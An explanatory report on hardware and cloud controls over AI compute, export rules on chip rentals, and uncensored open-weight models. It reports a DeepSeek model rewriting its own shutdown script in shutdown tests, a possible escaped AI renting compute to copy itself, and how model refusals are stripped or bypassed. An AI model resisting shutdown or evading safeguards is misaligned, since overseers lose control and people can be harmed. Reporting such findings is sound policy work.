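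A chip that strictly followed this rule could not run today's language models, which are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the approved programs would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of these networks are too messy to prove much about. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite these methods as ordinary software. *provably safe ai*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule also seems to prevent training, because training a new network means running it before anyone has proved that it is safe.

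Writing the proofs has become much easier since 2023. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems could also write code and prove it correct in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. These results do not show that ordinary software can reproduce everything a large neural network does.

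### A second processor beside the chip

A less demanding design lets neural networks run and checks measurable facts about how people train and use them. It is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, and a British public research funder, ARIA, commissioned a three-part study of it. In the first part, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a system that would work as follows:

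1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", whose design is public so that outsiders can look for backdoors.
2. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into and out of the AI chip.
3. The guarantee processor records how the chip produced each result and signs this record, called a receipt, with a secret key.
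4. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their receipts into a general claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The developer can prove the claim to a regulator without revealing its data or weights.
5. If someone with the authority to do so has set binding rules, the guarantee processor blocks work that would break them.
6. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys. It may also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses.

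The blocking in step 5 is optional, and a system without it would only verify claims.

The guarantee processor could monitor the chip's memory, its instructions, its electricity use and the data it exchanges with other chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends using several of these sources, since a cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently. The data exchanged between chips matters most in a large training run, where each chip on its own appears to be doing standard matrix multiplication.

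When chips pass results back and forth, a count of the operations behind a model can include the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if A added B's total, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own, it would get 5,000. FlexHEG avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip that contributed. When new data arrives, the guarantee processor keeps the higher figure for each chip, so A stays at 2,000 and B at 1,000. With a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

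A developer could still stop at the limit and bring the half-trained model back in, disguised as data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to confirm where large amounts of outside data came from, or else impose a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 would take about two and a half years. The rule would slow cheating considerably, but an honest developer with a lot of new data would also have to wait or pay for an audit.

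The guarantee processor holds a list of authorised parties and accepts an update to its rules only if enough of them have signed it. The list could contain only the chip's owner, or a group of governments. For a treaty, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, suggests that a few major states or blocs should all have to sign any change. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without a current version would lock. A majority could extend the old version, so that one state couldn't shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

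The system would cost honest users money and use some of their chips' computing power. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% where regulations require the system. They estimate that encrypting traffic on the fastest links between Nvidia H100 chips would take about 3% of the chips' computing power, and encrypting traffic to memory about 11%. The enclosure also makes repairs harder and has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200 chip.

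### Licence checks and existing counters

Two other designs would be simpler. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares them with FlexHEG.

One design, by Petrie, would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the block shuts down its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The owner needs a new signed licence to top it up. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The design uses expiring licences because an owner could block a remote "stop" signal but can't forge the signature on a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents such licensing as an option for less trusted buyers,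 or for the future if the risks grow.

The cheapest design would reuse counters already on the chip. The H100 has them for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and a manufacturer could add a maximum that depends on a licence. But the counters exist for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat and would use them mainly for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate. FlexHEG would be better for agreements between rival states. Its single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, although breaching it would compromise the whole system.

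How secure these designs would be depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid fees would probably look for software flaws, which existing protections such as signed firmware can address. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment that extracts keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb the voltage at the moment the chip checks a licence. A state could open the chip and edit its circuits, and Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably break the best enclosures available today.

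The attacker would have to tamper with each chip separately, so Ansari sees a greater danger in a state planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip produced. Ansari thinks the realistic standard is the one used for nuclear inspections, which allows that tampering may be possible but requires that it leave evidence. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose inspectors can examine the chips, but it offers little protection against a group that has hidden its chips from them.

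### Twenty mechanisms and the needs of a treaty

Ansari's paper covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms, a different set from the run-time controls in *Beyond Training*. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates the technical feasibility of each on a four-point scale, with different ratings for different versions of some mechanisms.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
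|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG, off-switches |
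| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties give cryptographic approval |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. Counting operations on the chip, proof of training and FlexHEG could help with that problem, but all three still require research.

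Physical inspection also suits a treaty, and governments could begin it now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. This works for counting and locating chips, but finding out what the chips have computed is harder. Without secure hardware, rival states would probably have to give inspectors some of the access to code or data that they most want to withhold.

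Verification would also have to make cheating unattractive. *International Security Applications* has a simple model of a race between two states, and its figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a state values keeping the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. The race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if there is no catastrophe, the state that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. A state that considers catastrophe worse than defeat would do better to comply.

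The result depends heavily on the assumed figures. It also requires fast detection, because a state that cheats unnoticed for long enough may raise its chance of winning well above 75%.

### Chips already sold

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take about four more years. If the firms started in January 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that by then governments may have lost the power to demand such features. They have that power because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's two scenarios this advantage fades by about 2032 or about 2036.

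Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years by a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make older chips useless for frontier development. But a chip that is too old to train a frontier model can still run an existing one. So for many years, a requirement on new chips would not stop someone from running an uncensored model on old ones.

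Data centres could add controls to existing hardware by replacing the network cards that connect their servers with versions that act as guarantee processors, or by putting seals and cameras on their machines. Manufacturers could also issue new firmware. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Developers have since built a prototype that measures power use, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full FlexHEG design or Petrie's off-switches, or tested them against physical attack.

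All these additions require the owner's cooperation, or at least access to the machines. They could work for data centres that governments already know about, but the buyer of a smuggled server has no reason to install them.

### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out what matters. Commenters on *provably safe ai* asked how anyone would express a rule against helping terrorists spread harmful viruses in mathematics, since it would need exact definitions of "terrorist", "virus" and "help". One commenter noted that nobody can even formally define which pictures show a dog. The best definition available is whatever a trained neural network has learned, but the proofs were meant to make neural networks unnecessary.

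A co-author of *Provably safe systems* replied in the same discussion that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, programmers already know how to specify that software must not expose private information. For dangerous equipment, the first rules could be digital versions of existing ones, such as the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

That answer works for a DNA synthesiser, where a rule can refer to the sequence someone wants to make, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose AI chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for software flaws, which may run the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. They would have the hardware check what it can measure, such as the amount of training compute or a safety test score, and leave the rest to inspectors, whistleblowers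 and intelligence agencies.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. The LessWrong reviewer replies that this helps only if people have specified exactly the right property and searched for a proof with unlimited computing power. In practice, a failed search may mean only that the property was stricter than necessary or that the proof was too long to find.

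### Who controls the rules

Anyone who can change the rules or issue the licences gains power over every chip that depends on them. A government could deny a licence to a company it dislikes. If chips had to pass location checks to keep working, whoever ran the landmark servers could change the permitted area, or disable one owner's chips by not responding to their checks. Countries that import chips would have particular reason to object, since the few countries that produce them could control computers all over the world.

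Petrie and colleagues propose several protections. Chips could contact landmark servers anonymously and accept replies from servers in several countries. Licences could require approval from several governments, or from any one of a group of governments. The hardware could have a permanent "bill of rights" that allows small clusters of chips and certain approved programs. The designers would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it out of personal devices.

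Most of these protections create new problems. The operator of a landmark server could refuse to answer anonymous requests. Nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the permanent rules. If every major state has a veto, the state most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules are. If a majority can extend them instead, two of three blocs could threaten to let the third's chips lock.

*International Security Applications* describes a worse possibility, in which one state could secretly learn how to disable the controls and then veto any change to the rules, leaving it the only state free to break them. The study concedes that even the risk of this might make binding rules unacceptable to major states.

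The designers have also given up some of the original idea. David Dalrymple, who proposed it and co-authored the first part, envisaged chips that would enforce agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone, with permanent limits on what future updates could demand. Petrie and colleagues now consider this infeasible, at least at first, partly because there is "little guarantee" that those who set the rules would restrict themselves.

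They see more promise in chips that only verify claims. Such a chip has no off-switch, and its owner can refuse to prove anything, although a government could still punish the refusal. This avoids most of the new power over owners that enforcement would create, but it also loses the advantage that enforcement has against terrorists, who may not care about punishment.

### Smaller and more scattered training runs

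Developers keep finding ways to train models of a given ability with less compute, so a fixed limit on operations, even if perfectly enforced, does less each year to stop people from building dangerous models. Lowering the limit to catch small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects, according to research by Puri that Ansari cites.

Training is also becoming easier to spread out. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The chips that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and such infrequent communication makes a shared training run harder to recognise from network traffic. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Ansari notes that nobody yet knows how well scattered training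 can keep up with the frontier.

FlexHEG partly addresses training split across data centres, because its record of operations travels with the data. If ten data centres each did a tenth of the work, the record would still show a single total. This works only if all their chips have guarantee processors. No comparable mechanism keeps a compute limit effective as algorithms improve, so regulators would have to keep adjusting the limit or add tests of what a model can do.

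The designers accept that their mechanisms can govern only the most compute-intensive AI. O'Gara and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that the most capable models pose the greatest danger. Petrie and colleagues add that FlexHEG could keep such a model encrypted, so that it would run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. This could protect a closed model from theft, but it would not affect weights a developer has already published.

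The hardware also would not stop most people from running those weights. The designers see little point in restricting computing power that malicious actors could get anyway, so they would permanently exempt small clusters up to roughly that amount.

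## Identifying who rents AI chips from cloud providers

Many AI developers rent chips because building their own data centre would cost too much. A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own building and can cut off a customer at any time, without special hardware, whereas a seller can't recall a chip once the buyer has it. This gives regulators a way to stop someone from using rented chips, but it is difficult to know which customers to cut off.

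### What a provider can see and do

A cloud provider learns a lot about its customers without reading their data. To bill them, it needs a name, an address and a means of payment, and it has to count chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use). It also knows which machines the customer wanted connected and at what speed, how much data passes between them, and how much electricity the machines use.

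The number of chip-hours a customer uses limits how much computation it can have done. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so one chip-hour yields at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Regardless of what its files contain, a customer that has used a million chip-hours in this format can't have used more than 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train a model.

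The other records help with workload classification, or working out what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks at a nearly constant power level, and the chips exchange results at regular intervals over the fastest links available. The load on a chatbot service instead rises and falls with the time of day, and its servers exchange much less data with each other. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, can reveal both the type of job and the amount of compute it used. The paper proposes that providers secure their infrastructure, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

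Like monitoring on the chip, classification can't reveal a customer's purpose. A customer can also disguise a training run, for example by adding useless work between steps, though it still pays for the wasted chip time. On a single server there is almost nothing to classify, because an open-weight model uses the hardware in the same way whether it is writing advertisements or fraudulent emails.

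A cloud provider can sometimes investigate a customer using only its own business records. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own records, such as the customer's use of storage in the Netherlands, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the report and were enough to justify ending the services. But journalists raised the suspicion, and Microsoft had served the unit for years without acting on what its records contained.

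### Know-your-customer checks above a threshold

In 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips from them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to change this with a scheme modelled on banking, an idea that Microsoft had also put forward. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, high enough to leave out everyone except developers of frontier models, and revises it as training methods improve.
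2. Providers verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud and keep records.
3. Providers report any customer that matches a high-risk profile written by the government.
4. The government can require providers to refuse service to particular customers, such as companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

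The proposal was meant to close a gap in export controls, since a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them. It was also meant to help the American government identify who was training very powerful models, at home as well as abroad. Egan and Heim suggest that this second aim might require the scheme to cover large technology companies that train on their own chips, because otherwise the biggest developers would not be covered. They add that an AI system that had escaped its operators might try to rent computers to run copies of itself, and that checking for a real legal entity behind every account would make this harder.

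Egan and Heim deliberately excluded the computing needed to run a finished model, so their scheme covers the creation of new frontier models and was not designed to catch someone who misuses an existing one.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 draft

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that was much broader in one respect, because it covered every American provider of "infrastructure as a service". This means any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice, from a small server for a personal website to a cluster of AI chips. According to the law firm DWT, the draft had two main parts.

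The first was a customer identification programme. Each provider would have to find out whether the people who ultimately owned or controlled an account were American. For foreign customers, it would have to collect and verify a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Every year it would certify its programme to the Commerce Department and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Foreign companies that resold an American provider's services would also need a programme. The American provider would have to make sure they complied, and its main sanction would be to end the relationship.

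The second part, on AI, would have required a provider to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's rental could result in the training of a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". According to DWT, these capabilities include finding software flaws, deceiving people and spreading disinformation. Nearly every strong general-purpose model has some of them, so in practice the technical conditions that the department planned to publish separately would have determined which models were covered. The civil penalty for breaking the rule was up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

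The two parts depended on different presidential orders. President Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the training reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The order on identity checks remained in force, so the department could still have finished that part. But Congress was still debating much weaker measures in June 2026, when two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries, but would not require them to.

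### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS had helped create the gap that the draft was meant to narrow. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the agency said in a 2009 opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not apply to providing computing power over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy them.

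The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, gets around the old opinion by regulating the chips rather than the service. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS decides on applications case by case.

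The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European customers and later begins to serve a Chinese company on a significant scale, its owner or operator must get a licence then, even if it took no part in the original export. Exporters and data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is in effect a know-your-customer rule for the companies it covers, but its purpose is to establish customers' nationality, and it imposes no general duty to look for dangerous uses.

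"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, the measure of computing power in American export controls). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. If the limit covered only single data centres, an operator could stay under it by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

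Data centres that were already serving such companies on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline may depend on how quickly BIS works. The law firm Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The rule is "interim final", so it binds companies now, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects.

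BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products in an online shop or videos on a social network, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. To comply with the rule, providers therefore have to be able to tell what kind of job a customer is running. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips for its video app could switch them to training a language model overnight. Traffic and power records may help providers notice, though a company running both kinds of job on the same cluster would be hard to assess from outside.

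The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

The rule does not seem to cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), it would give the Commerce Department power to license remote access, so a foreign company would need permission to use a controlled chip over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* tracker lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee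 and awaiting a Senate vote. The bill would also make the November rule harder to challenge in court, because Congress would have established that export controls can cover chip rentals.

### How much computing the threshold allows

To find a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. For comparison, Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives 4,800 as the level at which export controls cover a single chip regardless of its other features. A data centre could thus rent out 2,500 chips at that lower level before reaching 12,000,000, but fewer H100s:

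1. 12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is about 760 chips.
2. At full speed, 760 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second.
3. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their full speed, the figure falls to 3 × 10^17.
4. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 8 × 10^23 operations a month.

The table compares this rate with the thresholds in European and American AI law.

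| Legal threshold | Operations | Time needed by 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU: a model usually counts as general-purpose | 10^23 | About 4 days |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 13 months |
| California and New York: frontier developer | 10^26 | About 10.5 years |

A Chinese company that stays just below the limit at one data centre could therefore train a respectable model, but could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time. The margin is smaller than in the table, however, because many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because each number has half as many bits. In the best case, this would cut the training time from 13 months to about six and a half.

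DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Renting that cluster today would require a licence because its TPP is about 32 million. With 760 chips, the same training would take about five months instead of two, so the rule would have delayed V3 but not prevented it.

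Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold and run the model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the server's total TPP is about 126,000, or 1% of the threshold. Many smaller open-weight models fit on one chip.

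This largely determines which malicious actors the rule reaches. A fraudster or would-be terrorist who wants to run an uncensored model needs a hundredth of the threshold or less, and is unlikely to be a company based in China. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals also stays far below the threshold. That leaves companies in China and other embargoed countries that want to train large models or run them for many users at once. BIS says it is worried about military and intelligence uses, such as cyber-espionage and weapons development. These threats come from states, and a threshold of this size is a sensible way to address them.

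Lowering the threshold to a single server to catch individuals would require providers to check universities, start-ups and hobbyists, and would still miss anyone with a suitable computer at home. Identity checks on such small rentals could give the police a name to start from after a crime. They would do less to prevent the crime, because the provider could not tell the criminal's rental from thousands of similar ones.

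### False names, split jobs and foreign data centres

A customer can easily open a small account through a shell company whose papers are in order, but a large account is harder to open this way. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, and a provider renting out that many to one customer usually wants to know who will pay. But a provider can trace owners only as far as foreign company registers allow, and some providers may prefer not to look. The provider may also be part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of Megaspeed in the Super Micro case, and then its customer checks offer little protection.

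Criminals can also take over the account of a customer who has passed every check. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The group bypassed the models' safeguards and sold others access, along with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

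Identity checks would not have stopped this group, since the accounts belonged to legitimate businesses. Because Microsoft operated the models, it could study the requests and see how the group got past the filters, which a company renting out only chips could not do. If the group had run an open-weight model on stolen chip time, the provider might have noticed only an unusual bill.

Any rule with a threshold is vulnerable to customers who split a training run among providers. For example, a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies and stay below the limit at each one. The November rule adds up linked data centres, and BIS may have to decide whether three separate companies' data centres become "linked" when one customer connects the machines it rents from them. Egan and Heim expected this evasion and called for providers to share information, with government guidance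 on how to do so without breaking competition law. Alternatively, every provider could report its large customers to one agency, which could add up the totals.

The 2024 draft would have bound only American companies and their resellers, so a customer could have avoided it by using a foreign provider unconnected to them. The November rule applies based on the chip used, so it also binds, for example, a Malaysian company that rents out Nvidia hardware, but not a data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

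BIS can't easily fine or search a company in Malaysia, but it can stop that company from buying more American chips. This threatens a data centre that needs each new generation of hardware to keep its customers much more than an operator that plans to earn what it can from the chips it has. The agency has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. Detection is still harder than punishment, because a licence is required only when a company has "knowledge" of the use, and BIS has to learn of the rental before it can show what the company knew.

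### Privacy, cost and lost business

Egan and Heim argue that a scheme like theirs need not sacrifice privacy, because providers already hold the usage figures. Providers do hold them, but giving them to the government is a further disclosure. A company's chip-hours can reveal to officials, and to anyone who breaks into government systems, that it is preparing a major new model. American law also restricts such transfers. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act say that existing law prevents providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, and that firms that suspect misuse therefore face legal uncertainty.

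The bill would remove that obstacle for suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. IANS reports that the bill would permit voluntary reports, but quotes John Moolenaar, one of its two sponsors, as saying it will "require" providers to protect national security by verifying users' identities. The difference matters for privacy because a duty to verify identity applies to all customers in a defined group, while a power to report lets the provider decide who is suspicious. A provider may then treat a customer's nationality as grounds for suspicion.

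The objection is strongest against identity checks without a threshold, as in the 2024 draft. A foreign journalist who rents a small server to publish leaked documents may have good reason not to give an American company a copy of their passport, and gains nothing from a rule meant to detect dangerous AI. The draft let the department exempt providers that followed good security practices, but it did not exempt small customers. A threshold removes most of this problem, because private individuals don't rent 760 H100s and a company that does has already signed a contract in its own name.

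Checking a few hundred large customers costs little compared with what they pay, but checking millions of small ones would be expensive by the same measure, and the burden would fall hardest on small hosting companies. In 2024, BIS believed that many providers already took most of the steps in its draft, but it did not know what the rest would cost and asked for estimates. The November rule puts most of its burden on data centres abroad, which have to trace their customers' owners, keep track of linked sites and in some cases wait for a licence before serving a client.

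Lost business is the hardest objection to weigh because it is also an argument about security. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies because they expected it to reduce the American share of the cloud market and push China to concentrate on its own chips or find computing elsewhere. They also saw value in keeping these customers, because a provider can see how much computing a Chinese developer uses and cut it off while the developer rents American chips, but nobody outside China can do either once the developer has its own.

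That argument supports a licence over a ban, and the November rule is close to what Egan and Heim recommended. It allows small rentals without a licence and larger ones with one. Its effect depends largely on how BIS uses its discretion. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule becomes a ban above 12,000,000 TPP, with the drawbacks they described. If it grants most applications on condition that the data centre reports what the customer does, the United States would keep the revenue and the information, but Chinese developers would have the computing power that the chip controls were meant to deny them.

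## Open-weight language models with their safeguards removed

Rules for large cloud customers miss most of the people who might misuse an open-weight model, because a single server, or even a laptop, is often enough to run one. The remaining places to intervene are the developer, before it publishes the weights, and the websites and companies that distribute the model afterwards.

### Why a release is permanent

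A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct, restrict or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy, which remains even if the developer deletes the original. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already published. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release.

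Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually teach them in a short stage of training, after a much longer one that gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

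Only one person has to remove a model's refusals. That person can publish the modified model, and people with no technical skill can then download it.

Removing the provider's filters can also change how a model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia AI's shutdown tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

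### How far open-weight models lag

The danger of an uncensored model depends on what it can do, and the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, measured the lag in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

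The most recently measured lag is slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests, though Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026.

Open models may lag closed ones by more than four months. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

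The lag gives defenders a short time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The American developer competes with Z.AI, but the five-month lag its report implies is close to the independent measurements.

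Most individuals can't run the largest models at home, so hobbyists usually work with much smaller and weaker ones. This hardware limit offers only temporary protection, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### How copying keeps models available

Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, traced who makes uncensored models and how they spread. Their study, which the security company 10a Labs published in September, covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. They searched the site with 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 repositories (project folders) they had found. It classed 12,360 as connected with removing safeguards:

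| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Uncensored models merged with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many laptops can hold.

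The people who remove safeguards and the people who make compressed copies are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest, which takes requests from users, made 36%. The third-largest describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so the true concentration may be higher.

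Garcia and colleagues conclude that these models stay available more because people copy existing ones than because people produce new ones. An automated tool for removing safeguards appeared in November 2025, and the number of new original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the number of applications built on uncensored models had begun to climb earlier, in mid-2025, and went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program with its own model library that lets a user install a model with one command. Of the applications in the study, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing suggests that convenience contributed more to the rise than the number of models did, but doesn't prove this, because open-weight models also improved during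 2025.

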